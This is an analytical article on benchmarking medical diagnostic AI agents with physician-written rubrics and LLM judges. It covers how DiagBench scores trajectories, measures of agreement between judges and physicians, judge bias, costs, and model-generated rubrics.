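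Under these rules, the agent that first suspected appendicitis would lose no marks for doing so, but it would lose marks if it still favoured appendicitis after a positive pregnancy test and an ultrasound showing blood in the abdomen. An agent that ignored the woman's low blood pressure at the start would also lose marks. That penalty does not depend on hindsight, because the opening account included her blood pressure.

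Chen and colleagues have a separate rule for omissions. A missing action counts as unacceptable only if the patient needed it within the period covered by the current decision, or if the system explicitly declined it. Without this rule, a system that never mentioned a drug could receive the same penalty at every later decision point.

The judge splits each decision into parts, such as a test, a treatment or a factual claim, and rates each part for clinical validity (0 to 2) and potential harm (0 to 3), with a reason. A program then gives the decision the lowest validity and the highest harm among its parts, so a good test choice can't make up for a dangerous treatment. The validity scale proved too strict to use in full, so the team merged its top two levels. On the admissions from the study's Chinese teaching hospital, the judge had given the top rating to only 6 of 2,735 decisions.

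Hiding the later evidence is more dependable than the four rules, since a judge can't be swayed by results it never receives. The rules depend on the judge following them, and the team didn't run the same judge without them to measure their effect. The judge rated about twice as many decisions potentially unsafe as physicians did. Hindsight could explain some of that excess, but the physicians also knew the final diagnosis, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

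DiagBench's trajectories are already divided into turns, so for a criterion about an early decision, the team could easily cut the trajectory off after the relevant turn and send GPT-4o only that part. GPT-4o would still need the full record to judge criteria about the whole case, such as whether the agent ever ruled out a clot in the leg.

### What code can check

Some criteria don't need a judge. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish these from criteria that require interpretation: a preset rule can check the arithmetic of a drug dose, but deciding whether a note captured what mattered in a visit requires a reader. In DiagBench, the agent must name one test per turn after a fixed phrase, so a program can extract an ordered list of tests from each trajectory.

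Let t(X) be the number of the turn in which the agent orders test X, or infinity if it never does. Then the two most common checks are

"orders X" is met if t(X) < ∞

"orders X before Y" is met if t(X) < t(Y)

An agent passes the second check if it orders X and never orders Y, but fails if it orders neither. Physicians might prefer to excuse an agent that orders neither, but they would have to write that into the criterion. A judge model might decide this differently from case to case.

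Applied to the six criteria for the invented patient, the division looks like this:

| Criterion | Weight | What code can establish | What needs a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders a pregnancy test before any other test | 9 | Whether it was the first test | Nothing |
| Orders a pelvic ultrasound next | 8 | Whether it was the second test | Nothing |
| Orders blood typing | 7 | Whether it is on the list | Nothing |
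| Recommends resuscitation with fluids and blood | 10 | Nothing reliable | Whether the explanation recommends both |
| Asks for a surgeon | 10 | Nothing reliable | Whether the agent asks for one or only mentions surgery |
| Does not delay surgery with a CT scan | 6 | Whether and when the agent ordered a CT scan | Whether the scan would have caused a delay |

Code could decide whether the first three criteria are met, which carry 24 of the 50 points. It would give the same verdict every time and avoid the bias a judge model might have towards its own style. One test can have several names, which code alone may not match, but a language model could convert them to a standard list once per trajectory before the code checks the criteria.

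The resuscitation and surgeon criteria need a judge model because agents word this advice differently. Searching for the word "surgeon" would give credit to an agent that wrote "no need to call a surgeon yet".

In the real case of the infected leg, four of the nine criteria, worth 30 of the 54 points, are mainly about the order and timing of steps. Physicians would first have to reword the vague ones so that a program could test them. The program could also have compared the neutrophil count with its normal range and found that the condition for the wound culture criterion was never met.

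## How far judge models and physicians agree

Code can check only some of the criteria, so a judge model decides the rest. Researchers usually check the model's verdicts by having physicians judge the same criteria independently and counting how often the two agree. This agreement rate is easy to misread.

### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which two raters match. It can be high by chance when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If physicians find that agents fail 97% of the criteria, a judge model that always answers "No" will agree with them 97% of the time.

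Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters gave out their verdicts at random. If the judge marks a share m of the criteria as met and the physicians mark a share n, then pₑ = mn + (1 − m)(1 − n). A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Suppose a judge and the physicians agree on 96% of verdicts. If both mark half the criteria as met, the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is 0.50 and kappa is 0.92. If both mark only 3% as met, pₑ is 0.94 and kappa falls to about 0.31. In the 3% case, the judge and the physicians would each mark three out of 100 criteria as met, but only one of those would be the same.

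Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but sets pₑ = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of m and n. Some researchers prefer it because kappa can be very low when one verdict is rare, even if the raters almost always agree. Macro F1 treats the physicians' verdicts as correct and averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one.

| Measure | Half the criteria met | 3% met | 3% met, judge always answers "No" |
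|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Macro F1 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The judge that gives verdicts without reading anything has the highest AC1. A high AC1 therefore means little unless the study also reports how many criteria were met.

### DiagBench's check of its judge

Qiu and colleagues checked GPT-4o's rubric verdicts the same way they checked its matching of tests and diagnoses. Three physicians from the panel of twelve, all with over ten years of experience, judged each of 100 randomly chosen verdicts, and GPT-4o matched the majority on 96 of them. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 90% to 98%.

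Individual physicians matched the majority only 85% of the time on average. All three physicians match the majority when they are unanimous and two match when they split, so an average of 85% means they split on 45 of the 100 verdicts. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time.

GPT-4o agreed with the three physicians on 62%, 91% and 96% of verdicts, respectively. These figures imply that it contradicted a unanimous panel once and a split panel three times, siding with the majority on 42 of the 45 criteria that divided the physicians. The first physician must have been outvoted on at least 34 verdicts, although twelve people shared the work, so this "first physician" may be several people. GPT-4o's 96% agreement with the majority therefore depended on who was on the panel. If more of the panel had judged the criteria as the first physician did, many of the majority verdicts would have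 been reversed and that agreement would have dropped.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o acts as a standardised evaluator, less prone than people to variation and fatigue. Their figures support this only weakly, because the first physician lowered the physicians' average and the other two matched the majority about as often as GPT-4o did.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 criteria were met, so readers can't calculate kappa exactly. DiagBench's scores suggest somewhere between a quarter and a half, which would put kappa near 0.9. The high agreement is therefore probably not due to one verdict being rare. More importantly, the paper doesn't describe the four errors. The wrong verdicts may have been too generous or too strict, and they may have been on criteria worth 10 points or 2. The check also doesn't separate simple criteria, such as whether the agent ordered a test, from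 harder ones about timing or omissions. If the sample covered all fourteen systems evenly, each contributed only about seven verdicts, far too few to show whether GPT-4o treats any of them differently.

### How wrong verdicts change a score

Let s be the share of the points that a system truly earns. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of unmet criteria that the judge marks as met, and b the false-negative rate, the share of met criteria that it marks as unmet. If errors are equally common on heavy and light criteria, the judge credits a share 1 − b of the points the system earned and a share a of the points it didn't:

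expected score = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

This equals a + s(1 − a − b), so errors shrink the gap between any two systems' scores to 1 − a − b times its true size. If both error rates are 10%, a true score of 30% becomes 34% and a true score of 70% becomes 66%. The systems stay in the same order as long as the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

The ranking of systems can change if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose two systems both deserve 50%, and the judge wrongly credits 5% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejects 5% of met ones. Both systems should then score 50%. If the judge instead wrongly credits 15% of the second system's unmet criteria, that system scores 55% and appears better.

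On DiagBench, a judge error rate of 4% can move a system's score by about four points at most. Errors could change the gap between two systems by about eight points, but only if every error raised one system's score and lowered the other's. Outside the hospital cases, DiagAgent leads Claude-4-Sonnet by about 11 points. If the 4% rate holds for every system, judge errors alone can't explain that lead.

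### Larger comparisons

Most of the larger studies grade single written answers instead of trajectories. *ClinConsensus* has the most verdicts. Two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 (mostly residents) and one of 45 (mostly more senior), marked the same answers from eleven models to 250 cases. Each answer had 30 criteria, so each group gave 82,500 verdicts. Macro F1 between the groups averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the model. Low agreement often came from answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

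GPT-5.1, the benchmark's main judge, had an agreement of 0.78 with the first group and 0.74 with the second, so it agreed with the physicians about as much as they agreed with each other. But it was much stricter, marking 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups. These figures imply that GPT-5.1 rejected about 35% of the criteria that the first group considered met and accepted about 8% of those it considered unmet. With those error rates, a true gap of 10 points between two models would shrink to about 6.

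Without special training, Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, did slightly better than GPT-5.1, averaging 0.78. Training it on about 52,000 physician verdicts raised this to 0.83. Those verdicts were on answers from twelve other models, but probably to the same cases, so the trained judge may already have seen how physicians apply these particular criteria and might do less well on new ones. The ranking of models also depended somewhat on the judge. GPT-5.1 and the trained judge both put GPT-5.2 first, and four of their top five models were the same.

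For the Japanese consultations of JHealthBench-L, Hisada and colleagues had two physicians mark one model's answers independently. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, a kappa of 0.51. Physicians on the research team then settled the disagreements, which gave a reference set of 997 verdicts. Of nine judge set-ups, Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched off did best, with a kappa of 0.70. Switching reasoning on made it slightly worse. All nine had a higher F1 against the settled verdicts than the two physicians had against each other, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the physicians had no settled reference to match.

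*MedRealMM* compares three judge models with a physician panel on 1,797 criteria from 200 Chinese online consultations. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all the answers. Agreement between each judge and the panel, measured by AC1, was 0.81 to 0.83, which the team takes as evidence that the scoring is reliable. However, the panel gave the answers an average score of 59.5%, while the judges' averages ranged from 49.3% to 52.7%. The difference was concentrated in the criteria that reward good behaviour. AC1 between GPT-5 and the panel was 0.77 on those criteria and 0.92 on the criteria that subtract points for errors. Models trigger relatively few penalties, so some of that 0.92 probably comes from both GPT-5 and the panel answering "not met" most of the time.

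HealthBench's own check is the largest by number of physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians, usually two for each pair of criterion and answer. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met overall, they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, so their kappa was only about 0.36. The judge, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.71 against the physicians, near the top of the range for physicians against each other.

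| Benchmark | Physicians with each other | Judges with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| DiagBench | 70% raw agreement | 96% raw agreement with the majority |
| HealthBench | Macro F1 0.57 to 0.73, by theme | Macro F1 0.71 |
| *ClinConsensus* | Macro F1 0.71 to 0.84, by model | Macro F1 0.76 to 0.83, by judge |
| JHealthBench-L | Kappa 0.51 | Kappa 0.70 with settled verdicts (best judge) |
| *MedRealMM* | Not reported | AC1 0.81 to 0.83 |

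Judge models were stricter than physicians in both Chinese benchmarks and in *PatientAgentBench*, where they scored clinical safety almost one point lower than clinicians did on a five-point scale. *PatientAgentBench* still counts 79% of the safety scores as agreeing, because it allows a difference of one point. By this measure, a judge that scored every case exactly one point lower than the clinicians would be in 100% agreement with them.

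Judges can also be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians about whether an answer expressed appropriate uncertainty. The comparison covers only 50 items, and the kappa between the two clinicians was only 0.47. Still, benchmark developers can't assume that their judge is likely to err in the same direction as judges in another study.

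*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to DiagBench because it grades agents' trajectories. In its 750 cases, agents search real hospital records to answer audit questions, such as whether staff followed a protocol. A weighted rubric lists what an agent must and must not do. The paper also reports "defect-free accuracy", which counts a correct answer only if the agent broke none of the prohibitions. For the 16 systems tested, this was 4.8 to 14.8 points lower than ordinary accuracy.

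A measure like this needs a very accurate judge. Suppose a case has five prohibitions and the judge wrongly reports a violation of each one 2% of the time. About 10% of faultless trajectories would then fail (1 − 0.98⁵). The same errors would barely change an average over criteria. Chatrath and colleagues also use several models to produce the reference answers to the audit questions, and clinicians checked these answers on a subset of cases. Any mistake that the models share could remain in the unchecked cases.

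*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Studies that compared judges with experts often found moderate to strong agreement, but it varied a lot between tasks. The studies use raw agreement, kappa, correlations and other measures, so their results can't sensibly be averaged into one figure for how good judges are.

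### Agreement with itself, with other judges and with physicians

In papers on judge models, "reliable" may mean that a judge gives the same verdict when run twice, that several judges give the same verdict, or that physicians would give it too. Only agreement with physicians shows that the verdicts reflect clinical opinion.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured repeatability by running each of five judges three times on the same HealthBench items. Claude Haiku 4.5 never changed a verdict, while GPT-6 Luna gave different verdicts in 8.6% of the comparisons between runs. In JHealthBench-L, 7.3% of verdicts changed when the judge graded the same answers again using the same criteria. Qiu and colleagues don't report running GPT-4o more than once.

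Repeatability is necessary, since a judge that keeps changing its verdict can't always be right, but a judge can also repeat the same mistake. One criterion in a preliminary test by Han and Kim required that a reply ask the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the reply asked such questions and so failed, but then marked the criterion as met. The team ran the model with almost no randomness, so it would probably make the same error every time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges that gave highly repeatable results but correlated only weakly with a human panel.

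Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. Han and Kim tested whether a rubric could be improved without human verdicts. They split each rubric into small parts and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the parts on which the five judges disagreed most. As a control, they had it rewrite the same number of other parts, chosen at random. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for more than two raters.

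On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose from 0.58 to 0.65 when Claude rewrote the disputed parts, but was 0.57 when it rewrote random ones. The judges came to read the rubric more alike, but they agreed no more with human experts than before (the rank correlation was 0.50 before and 0.49 after).

On HealthBench, the rewriting made no clear difference to either kind of agreement, but the team had rewritten only five of the 34 criteria, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect. The evidence that judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with humans therefore comes from news summaries, though it could easily happen with a medical rubric too. For example, a model could rewrite DiagBench's criterion about considering osteomyelitis "appropriately" so that every judge accepts "cellulitis or osteomyelitis" as a final diagnosis. The judges would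 then agree perfectly, but only physicians can say whether that answer deserves the points.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) suggests that judge models are most likely to match people on criteria that can be checked against the answer. Five judge models and three human raters scored the same answers to questions about culture. On a rubric that raters could verify against the answer, agreement between judges and humans was 88% as high as agreement among the humans. On two more subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high. Although this evidence comes from outside medicine, it is another argument for checkable criteria such as "the agent orders blood typing".

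### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas studied why physicians disagreed in HealthBench. Differences between physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explain another 15.8%. Few of the physicians were therefore consistently strict or lenient, which makes DiagBench's outlying physician look unusual.

They attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variation to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to inconsistency within each physician. But their calculation has no term for the answer being graded, so the 81.8% doesn't measure disagreement alone. It also includes real differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't.

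The criterion being judged explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Differences between medical specialties were small, and a program given the full text of a case couldn't predict disagreement better than chance. Physicians disagreed most on borderline answers, but this partly follows from the method, because the measure of answer quality came from the same verdicts.

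A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders split on 28.0% of verdicts where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, but on only 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. This suggests that physicians can agree on how to mark an answer to an open medical question, as long as they know what the situation is.

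DiagBench creates gaps of this kind when the simulator's results don't match a criterion, as happened with the wound culture in the infected leg case. A written rule for such cases should prevent some disagreements between graders, but not most, because the uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variation in whether graders disagree.

No HealthBench physician graded the same item twice, so nobody knows how many of the splits come from inconsistency within a single physician's grading, though it could be many. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies and, for one borderline category, repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. DiagBench's panel could provide a first estimate by marking 50 of its 100 verdicts again a month later.

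### Whether disagreement limits what a judge can achieve

GPT-4.1 must be getting many verdicts wrong on which physicians agree, although Borgohain and Mariathas argue that its macro F1 of 0.71 mostly reflects the physicians' disagreement and shouldn't be read as a weakness of the model. Disagreement does limit the score, since a judge can match only one of two physicians who give opposite verdicts, but the limit is higher than 0.71. With 77% of verdicts "met" and splits on 22.5%, a judge that gave the right verdict whenever two physicians agreed and answered "not met" whenever they split would have a macro F1 of roughly 0.86.

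A judge model can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other. If two physicians share a common view of the criteria but each independently departs from it on 14% of verdicts, they will agree about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), which is close to what Hisada and colleagues observed. A judge that always gave the common view would agree with each of them 86% of the time, because only one physician's departures affect that comparison, while both physicians' departures affect their agreement with each other.

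This helps explain how judges in JHealthBench-L and *ClinConsensus* could outscore the physicians without more medical knowledge. It also means that a common claim in this literature, "agrees with physicians as well as they agree with each other", sets a weaker standard than it seems to. A judge could meet it while making about as many mistakes as a typical physician, and its mistakes may be more systematic.

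In DiagBench's sample of 100 verdicts, GPT-4o agreed with the three physicians 83% of the time on average. The physicians sometimes disagreed with each other, so no judge could have averaged more than 85%. A better judge could therefore have raised agreement on this sample by only about two percentage points. There was more to gain from criteria that the physicians would interpret the same way.

A majority vote also hides how contested a verdict was. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, one of the three raters was the paper's author, who agreed with one clinician on 47 of 50 items. The majority therefore mostly followed the author, and the team sensibly used the two independent clinicians as its main reference. Qiu and colleagues could report GPT-4o's agreement separately for unanimous and split verdicts. Going by their published figures, it agreed with 54 of 55 unanimous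 verdicts and 42 of 45 split ones.

### Whether judges favour their own developer's models

Several of these benchmarks use a judge from the same company as one of the systems it grades, which may bias the grades. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites evidence from research on language models in general that judges recognise and prefer text they generated themselves. It also cites later work that links this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, as well as to who made the model. If familiarity matters, a judge from another company is a partial safeguard, because models trained on similar data may write in similar ways.

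Rankings in medical benchmarks give mixed hints about whether judge models favour models from their own developer. In *ClinConsensus*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first, but so did a judge built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The Qwen-based judge also put Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus in the top three, while GPT-5.1 did not. This could be favouritism, but it could equally be that physicians like Qwen's answers, since the team trained that judge on physician verdicts. In JHealthBench-L, the main judge, Qwen3.8-27B, scored two Claude models and GPT-6.1-Sol well above itself.

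Han and Kim found that, on all three of their datasets, three Claude judges agreed with one another more than three small judges from different companies did. On HealthBench, the average kappa was 0.41 for the Claude judges and 0.38 for the others. The Claude group included larger models, so model size may explain the difference. The study measured how similarly the judges grade, not whether they favour Claude's answers. The result suggests that a panel of judges from one company provides fewer independent opinions than it has judges.

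A ranking isn't enough to tell whether a judge favours its own model family, because the system the judge ranks first may be the best one. The direct test is to have physicians mark answers from each system, then compare the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates across systems. A judge that favours its own family would have a higher false-positive rate or a lower false-negative rate on that family's answers. Detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 5% and 15% with any confidence would take about 150 unmet criteria per system, and DiagBench's check had only about seven verdicts per system.

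Self-preference probably doesn't explain DiagBench's main result. DiagAgent's largest version is built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so if GPT-4o, as the judge, favours OpenAI's models, DiagAgent's true lead over GPT-4o is larger than reported. Self-preference could still have affected the rankings below DiagAgent, including GPT-4o's second place on the outpatient notes.

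## What the method costs, and whether models can write the criteria

A rubric benchmark needs physicians' time, mostly before testing begins, and a judge model's verdicts for every system tested afterwards. The total is

total cost = F + nJ

where F is the one-off cost of writing, reviewing and weighting the criteria, n is the number of systems evaluated and J is the cost of judging one system.

### DiagBench's costs

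In DiagBench, two physicians write criteria for each case, a third reviews them and a fourth sets the weights. If we assume that each writer needs 20 minutes and the other two need 10 minutes each, a case takes one physician-hour, and about 400 cases take about 400 hours. At $100 an hour, F is about $40,000.

Qiu and colleagues compare 14 systems, which need 3,318 verdicts each, or 46,452 in total. If each request contains 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) and a million tokens cost $2.50, J is about $17 per system, and judging all 14 costs about $230. Physicians' time then makes up more than 99% of the total cost. If the requests cost ten times as much, the judge would still account for about 5%.

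These proportions probably explain why so few of DiagBench's cases have rubrics. Writing them for the other 1,858 cases at the same rate would cost about $186,000. Checking the judge also takes physicians' time, and Qiu and colleagues say they limited that check to 100 verdicts because of the cost.

Automatic metrics need no criteria. GPT-4o matches the tests and diagnoses in three short requests per case, or 6,771 per system for the whole benchmark. The metrics do need a reference path, but the physicians who wrote DiagBench's criteria needed one too, so writing the criteria is additional work.

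Having physicians grade every trajectory is the most expensive option. If a physician takes 10 minutes to read a trajectory and grade it without a rubric, 399 trajectories take 66.5 hours, which costs $6,650 per system at $100 an hour.

| Method, on the 399 cases with rubrics | One-off cost | Cost per system | Cost for 14 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic metrics | None beyond the reference paths | About $1 | About $13 |
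| Rubrics with a judge model | $40,000 | $17 | $40,200 |
| Physicians grade every trajectory | None | $6,650 | $93,100 |

All three methods also need trajectories. DiagGym, the simulator, keeps the compute for these low because it generates a test result in about half a second on one GPU. DiagAgent orders roughly 13,000 tests across the whole benchmark, which would take DiagGym about two GPU-hours. DeepSeek-v3 would need about 230 GPU-hours to simulate the same tests.

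### When reuse repays the writing

If physicians' grading costs P per system, writing rubrics pays for itself after

n = F / (P − J)

systems. With the figures above, the two methods cost about the same after six systems, and rubrics are cheaper from the seventh. The result depends heavily on how long physicians take to grade. At five minutes per trajectory, it takes 12 systems to break even, and at 20 minutes it takes three. If three physicians grade each trajectory for 10 minutes, as a careful study might require, two systems are enough. And if the physicians would use a rubric anyway, the judge model saves money from the first system.

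A team still developing an agent would reach these numbers quickly, because every new version counts as another system. Shah and colleagues, who evaluate notes written by Hyperscribe rather than diagnostic trajectories, tested seven versions on 823 cases, with ten notes per case for each version. Grading all 57,610 notes by hand would take about 4,800 hours at five minutes a note.

Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, an average of 17.7 minutes or $29.50 each. This average includes the time spent reading cases, comparing notes and writing rubrics that the team rejected. The team used only 1,646 of the accepted rubrics, so each one in use cost about $56.

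### A rubric for two cents

Shah and colleagues also had o3, an OpenAI model, write one rubric for each case. It received the same visit transcript, patient history and existing note as the clinicians. The 823 rubrics cost about $14 in total, or $0.02 each, more than a thousand times cheaper than the clinicians' rubrics.

Unlike the clinicians' rubrics, o3's did not have to pass the best-versus-worst test. If half of o3's rubrics had failed it, each accepted rubric would have cost only four cents. But the test requires a clinician to choose the best and worst notes first, which would bring back much of the expense.

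The team then compared how the rubrics ranked the ten notes for each case, using Kendall's tau:

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Here n is the number of notes, C is the number of pairs of notes that two rubrics put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. Ten notes form 45 pairs, so with no ties, a tau of 0.42 means the rubrics agree on about 32 pairs and disagree on about 13.

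| Version of Hyperscribe | Median score | Tau between two clinicians' rubrics | Tau between a clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2. New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3. Structured parameters | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Detection by section | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5. Newer models | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6. Cheaper mix of models | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
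| 7. Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the first four versions, clinicians' rubrics clearly agreed better with each other than with o3's. For the last three, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' at 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians. That advantage is small, since the difference between 0.38 and 0.46 is only about two pairs out of 45.

### Why bunched scores complicate the comparison

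The change came when Hyperscribe moved to newer models and most of its notes began to score near 100%. Suppose two rubrics differ in one criterion worth 10 points. The extra criterion cannot change the order of three notes that score 40, 60 and 80 on one rubric, but it can change the order or create a tie if they score 90, 100 and 100. Agreement then falls even though the clinicians are no less consistent than before.

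Random variation in the scoring also matters more. When the scoring model marked the same note twice against a clinician's rubric, the two scores were usually identical, but in about one case in 20 they differed by eight points or more. By the team's measure, the separation between notes shrank from 17–24 points in the early versions to 8 or 9 in the later ones, so a scoring difference that once had little effect on the ranking could now reverse it. Ties must also have become more common, and forms of tau vary in how they treat them.

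Shah and colleagues recognise this problem, which they call ceiling compression, but argue that it can't explain everything. If it were the only cause, agreement between clinicians' rubrics and o3's should have fallen too, but it rose slightly. They conclude that the model's rubrics also improved.

That conclusion is hard to accept, because o3 wrote only one rubric per case and the team applied it to all seven versions, so only the notes changed. Perhaps o3's criteria happened to capture the remaining differences between notes well, such as missing content. On average across the figures in the table, about two thirds of the change in the gap came from clinicians agreeing less with each other and one third from their agreeing more with o3. The results therefore support using o3's rubrics to rank fairly good notes cheaply, but they don't show that o3 learned to write better rubrics.

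The task also suited a model, because o3 was prompted to judge how faithfully a note recorded the visit, and nearly everything it needed was in the transcript or the chart. In DiagBench, the most important criterion may concern something absent from the record, such as giving fluids to a bleeding patient. Shah and colleagues warn that two rubrics can rank notes identically while rewarding different clinical qualities. They recommend using model-written rubrics for routine checks and keeping enough clinician-written ones to test them against. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study.

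DiagBench leaves more room for improvement, since even DiagAgent earns only about a third to a half of the points. As agents improve, physicians will have to write harder criteria or new cases, so F will no longer be a one-off cost.

### How much of a physician's rubric a model can reproduce

Counting how many of the physicians' criteria a model would have written itself is a more direct test of its rubric than comparing how the two rubrics rank notes. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) does this for 254 English conversations from HealthBench, whose rubrics grade single chat replies.

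Their system first searches trusted medical websites and condenses what it finds into a list of facts. It also lists what the user needs, including any important information missing from the question. It then drafts criteria, compares the draft with both lists, adds what is missing and removes unsupported items. Llama 3.3, an open model, performs every step. Each rubric takes about six model calls and 43 seconds.

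To measure the match, the team split the physicians' criteria into single requirements and had a model decide whether the generated rubric covered each one. The team also measured precision, the share of the generated requirements that appeared in the physicians' rubric.

| Rubric | Physicians' requirements covered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One general rubric for every question | 4.2% | 28.6% |
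| Llama 3.3, in one step | 6.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o, in one step | 40.8% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.3, with searching and checking | 50.2% | 29.2% |

The system helped a weaker model overtake GPT-4o, but it still missed half of what the physicians asked for. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese benchmark, it covered only 31.9%, compared with GPT-4o's 28.8%. The low precision is harder to interpret, because a requirement that the physicians left out may be either irrelevant or a sensible addition.

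Surprisingly, removing the step that listed medical facts lowered coverage on HealthBench by only 0.4 percentage points, whereas removing the step that analysed the user's needs lowered it by 14.6. Diagnostic agents in DiagBench receive a compiled history instead of a user's question, so the needs analysis, the most useful part of the system, may have less to analyse there.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics could help a judge detect a single error. A model changed one clinically important detail in a good answer, for example by removing a warning sign, and the judge scored both versions. With the generated rubrics, the judge scored the original higher in 38% of pairs and gave both versions the same score in the other 62%. Without a rubric, it preferred the original in 18.5%.

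### Better at detecting harm than at guiding improvement

A partial match may be enough for some purposes but not others. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing answers to 105 HealthBench questions, again single chat replies. Three models each wrote a rubric from the question alone. GPT-5.6-Terra, which had written the answers, then edited each one as little as possible to make it pass every generated criterion. Finally, a judge scored the edited answer against the physicians' rubric.

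The team measured the improvement as

improvement = net number of physicians' criteria gained / number the original answer failed

If an answer failed ten of the physicians' criteria, and an edit fixed two of those failures but caused a new one, the improvement would be 10%. Only edits based on rubrics from Anthropic's Opus 5 produced a statistically significant improvement, and it was just 11%. Rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash led to no statistically significant improvement.

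When GPT-5.6-Terra instead made its answers fail the generated criteria, they also lost 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had passed. When it made them fail the physicians' criteria, they lost 40% to 65% of the generated ones. So a team can use a generated rubric to detect that a new version has become much worse, but a higher score may not mean that physicians would see an improvement.

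The pattern also appeared when the team changed one criterion at a time, which addresses the objection that making an answer fail every criterion may ruin it so thoroughly that its score would drop on any rubric. When the model fixed a generated criterion that the original answer had failed, the score on the physicians' rubric did not change in 82% to 87% of cases. Breaking a criterion that the answer had passed left the score unchanged in 47% to 57% of cases. The generated and physician-written rubrics apparently share the points that a strong model already covers and differ on the points it misses.

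Chen and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a weaker model, a small version of Llama. Revising its answers with their generated rubrics raised its score on the physicians' criteria from 59.0% to 68.2%. Self-criticism without a rubric raised the score to 64.4%, and the physicians' own rubrics raised it to about 74%. The generated rubrics therefore added about four points over self-criticism, compared with about ten for the physicians' rubrics. The two studies are compatible because a weak model makes more obvious omissions, which a generated rubric can be used to correct.

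Both studies treat the physicians' rubrics as the standard, but those rubrics may not be entirely reliable. In one of the comparisons by Skalnes and colleagues, a physician's answer scored higher on HealthBench's rubrics than an answer meant to be poor only about 60% of the time. Some of the poor answers may have been reasonable, since they came from a model told to satisfy an unrelated rubric. Still, a generated criterion that is missing from the physicians' list isn't necessarily wrong.

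### One bank of criteria for every case

Another way to save physicians' time is to write the criteria once and select the relevant ones for each case. *RubricsTree* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Google, does this for assistants that answer health questions using a person's records and wearable data. A panel of one physician and eight health researchers and engineers curated its bank of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria, working from about 4,000 real questions.

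The criteria form a tree, with broad areas at the top and single checks at the ends of the branches. To select the criteria for each question, a model starts at the top and follows only the relevant branches. Its selections matched the experts' choices 80.6% of the time and took 5.6 seconds. Asking about each criterion separately matched them 76.1% of the time and took 64 seconds.

The tree also sets the weights. Each branch divides its weight equally among the branches below it, so

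weight = 1/b₁ × 1/b₂ × … × 1/bₖ

where each b is the number of branches at one level. If the tree has four main areas and one of them contains five criteria, each of those is worth 1/20. In an area with 20 criteria, each is worth 1/80. No physician has to choose the numbers, but the weight depends on how finely the authors divided an area and not on the danger to the patient. If a DiagBench tree put resuscitation and a follow-up appointment on the same branch, they would count equally.

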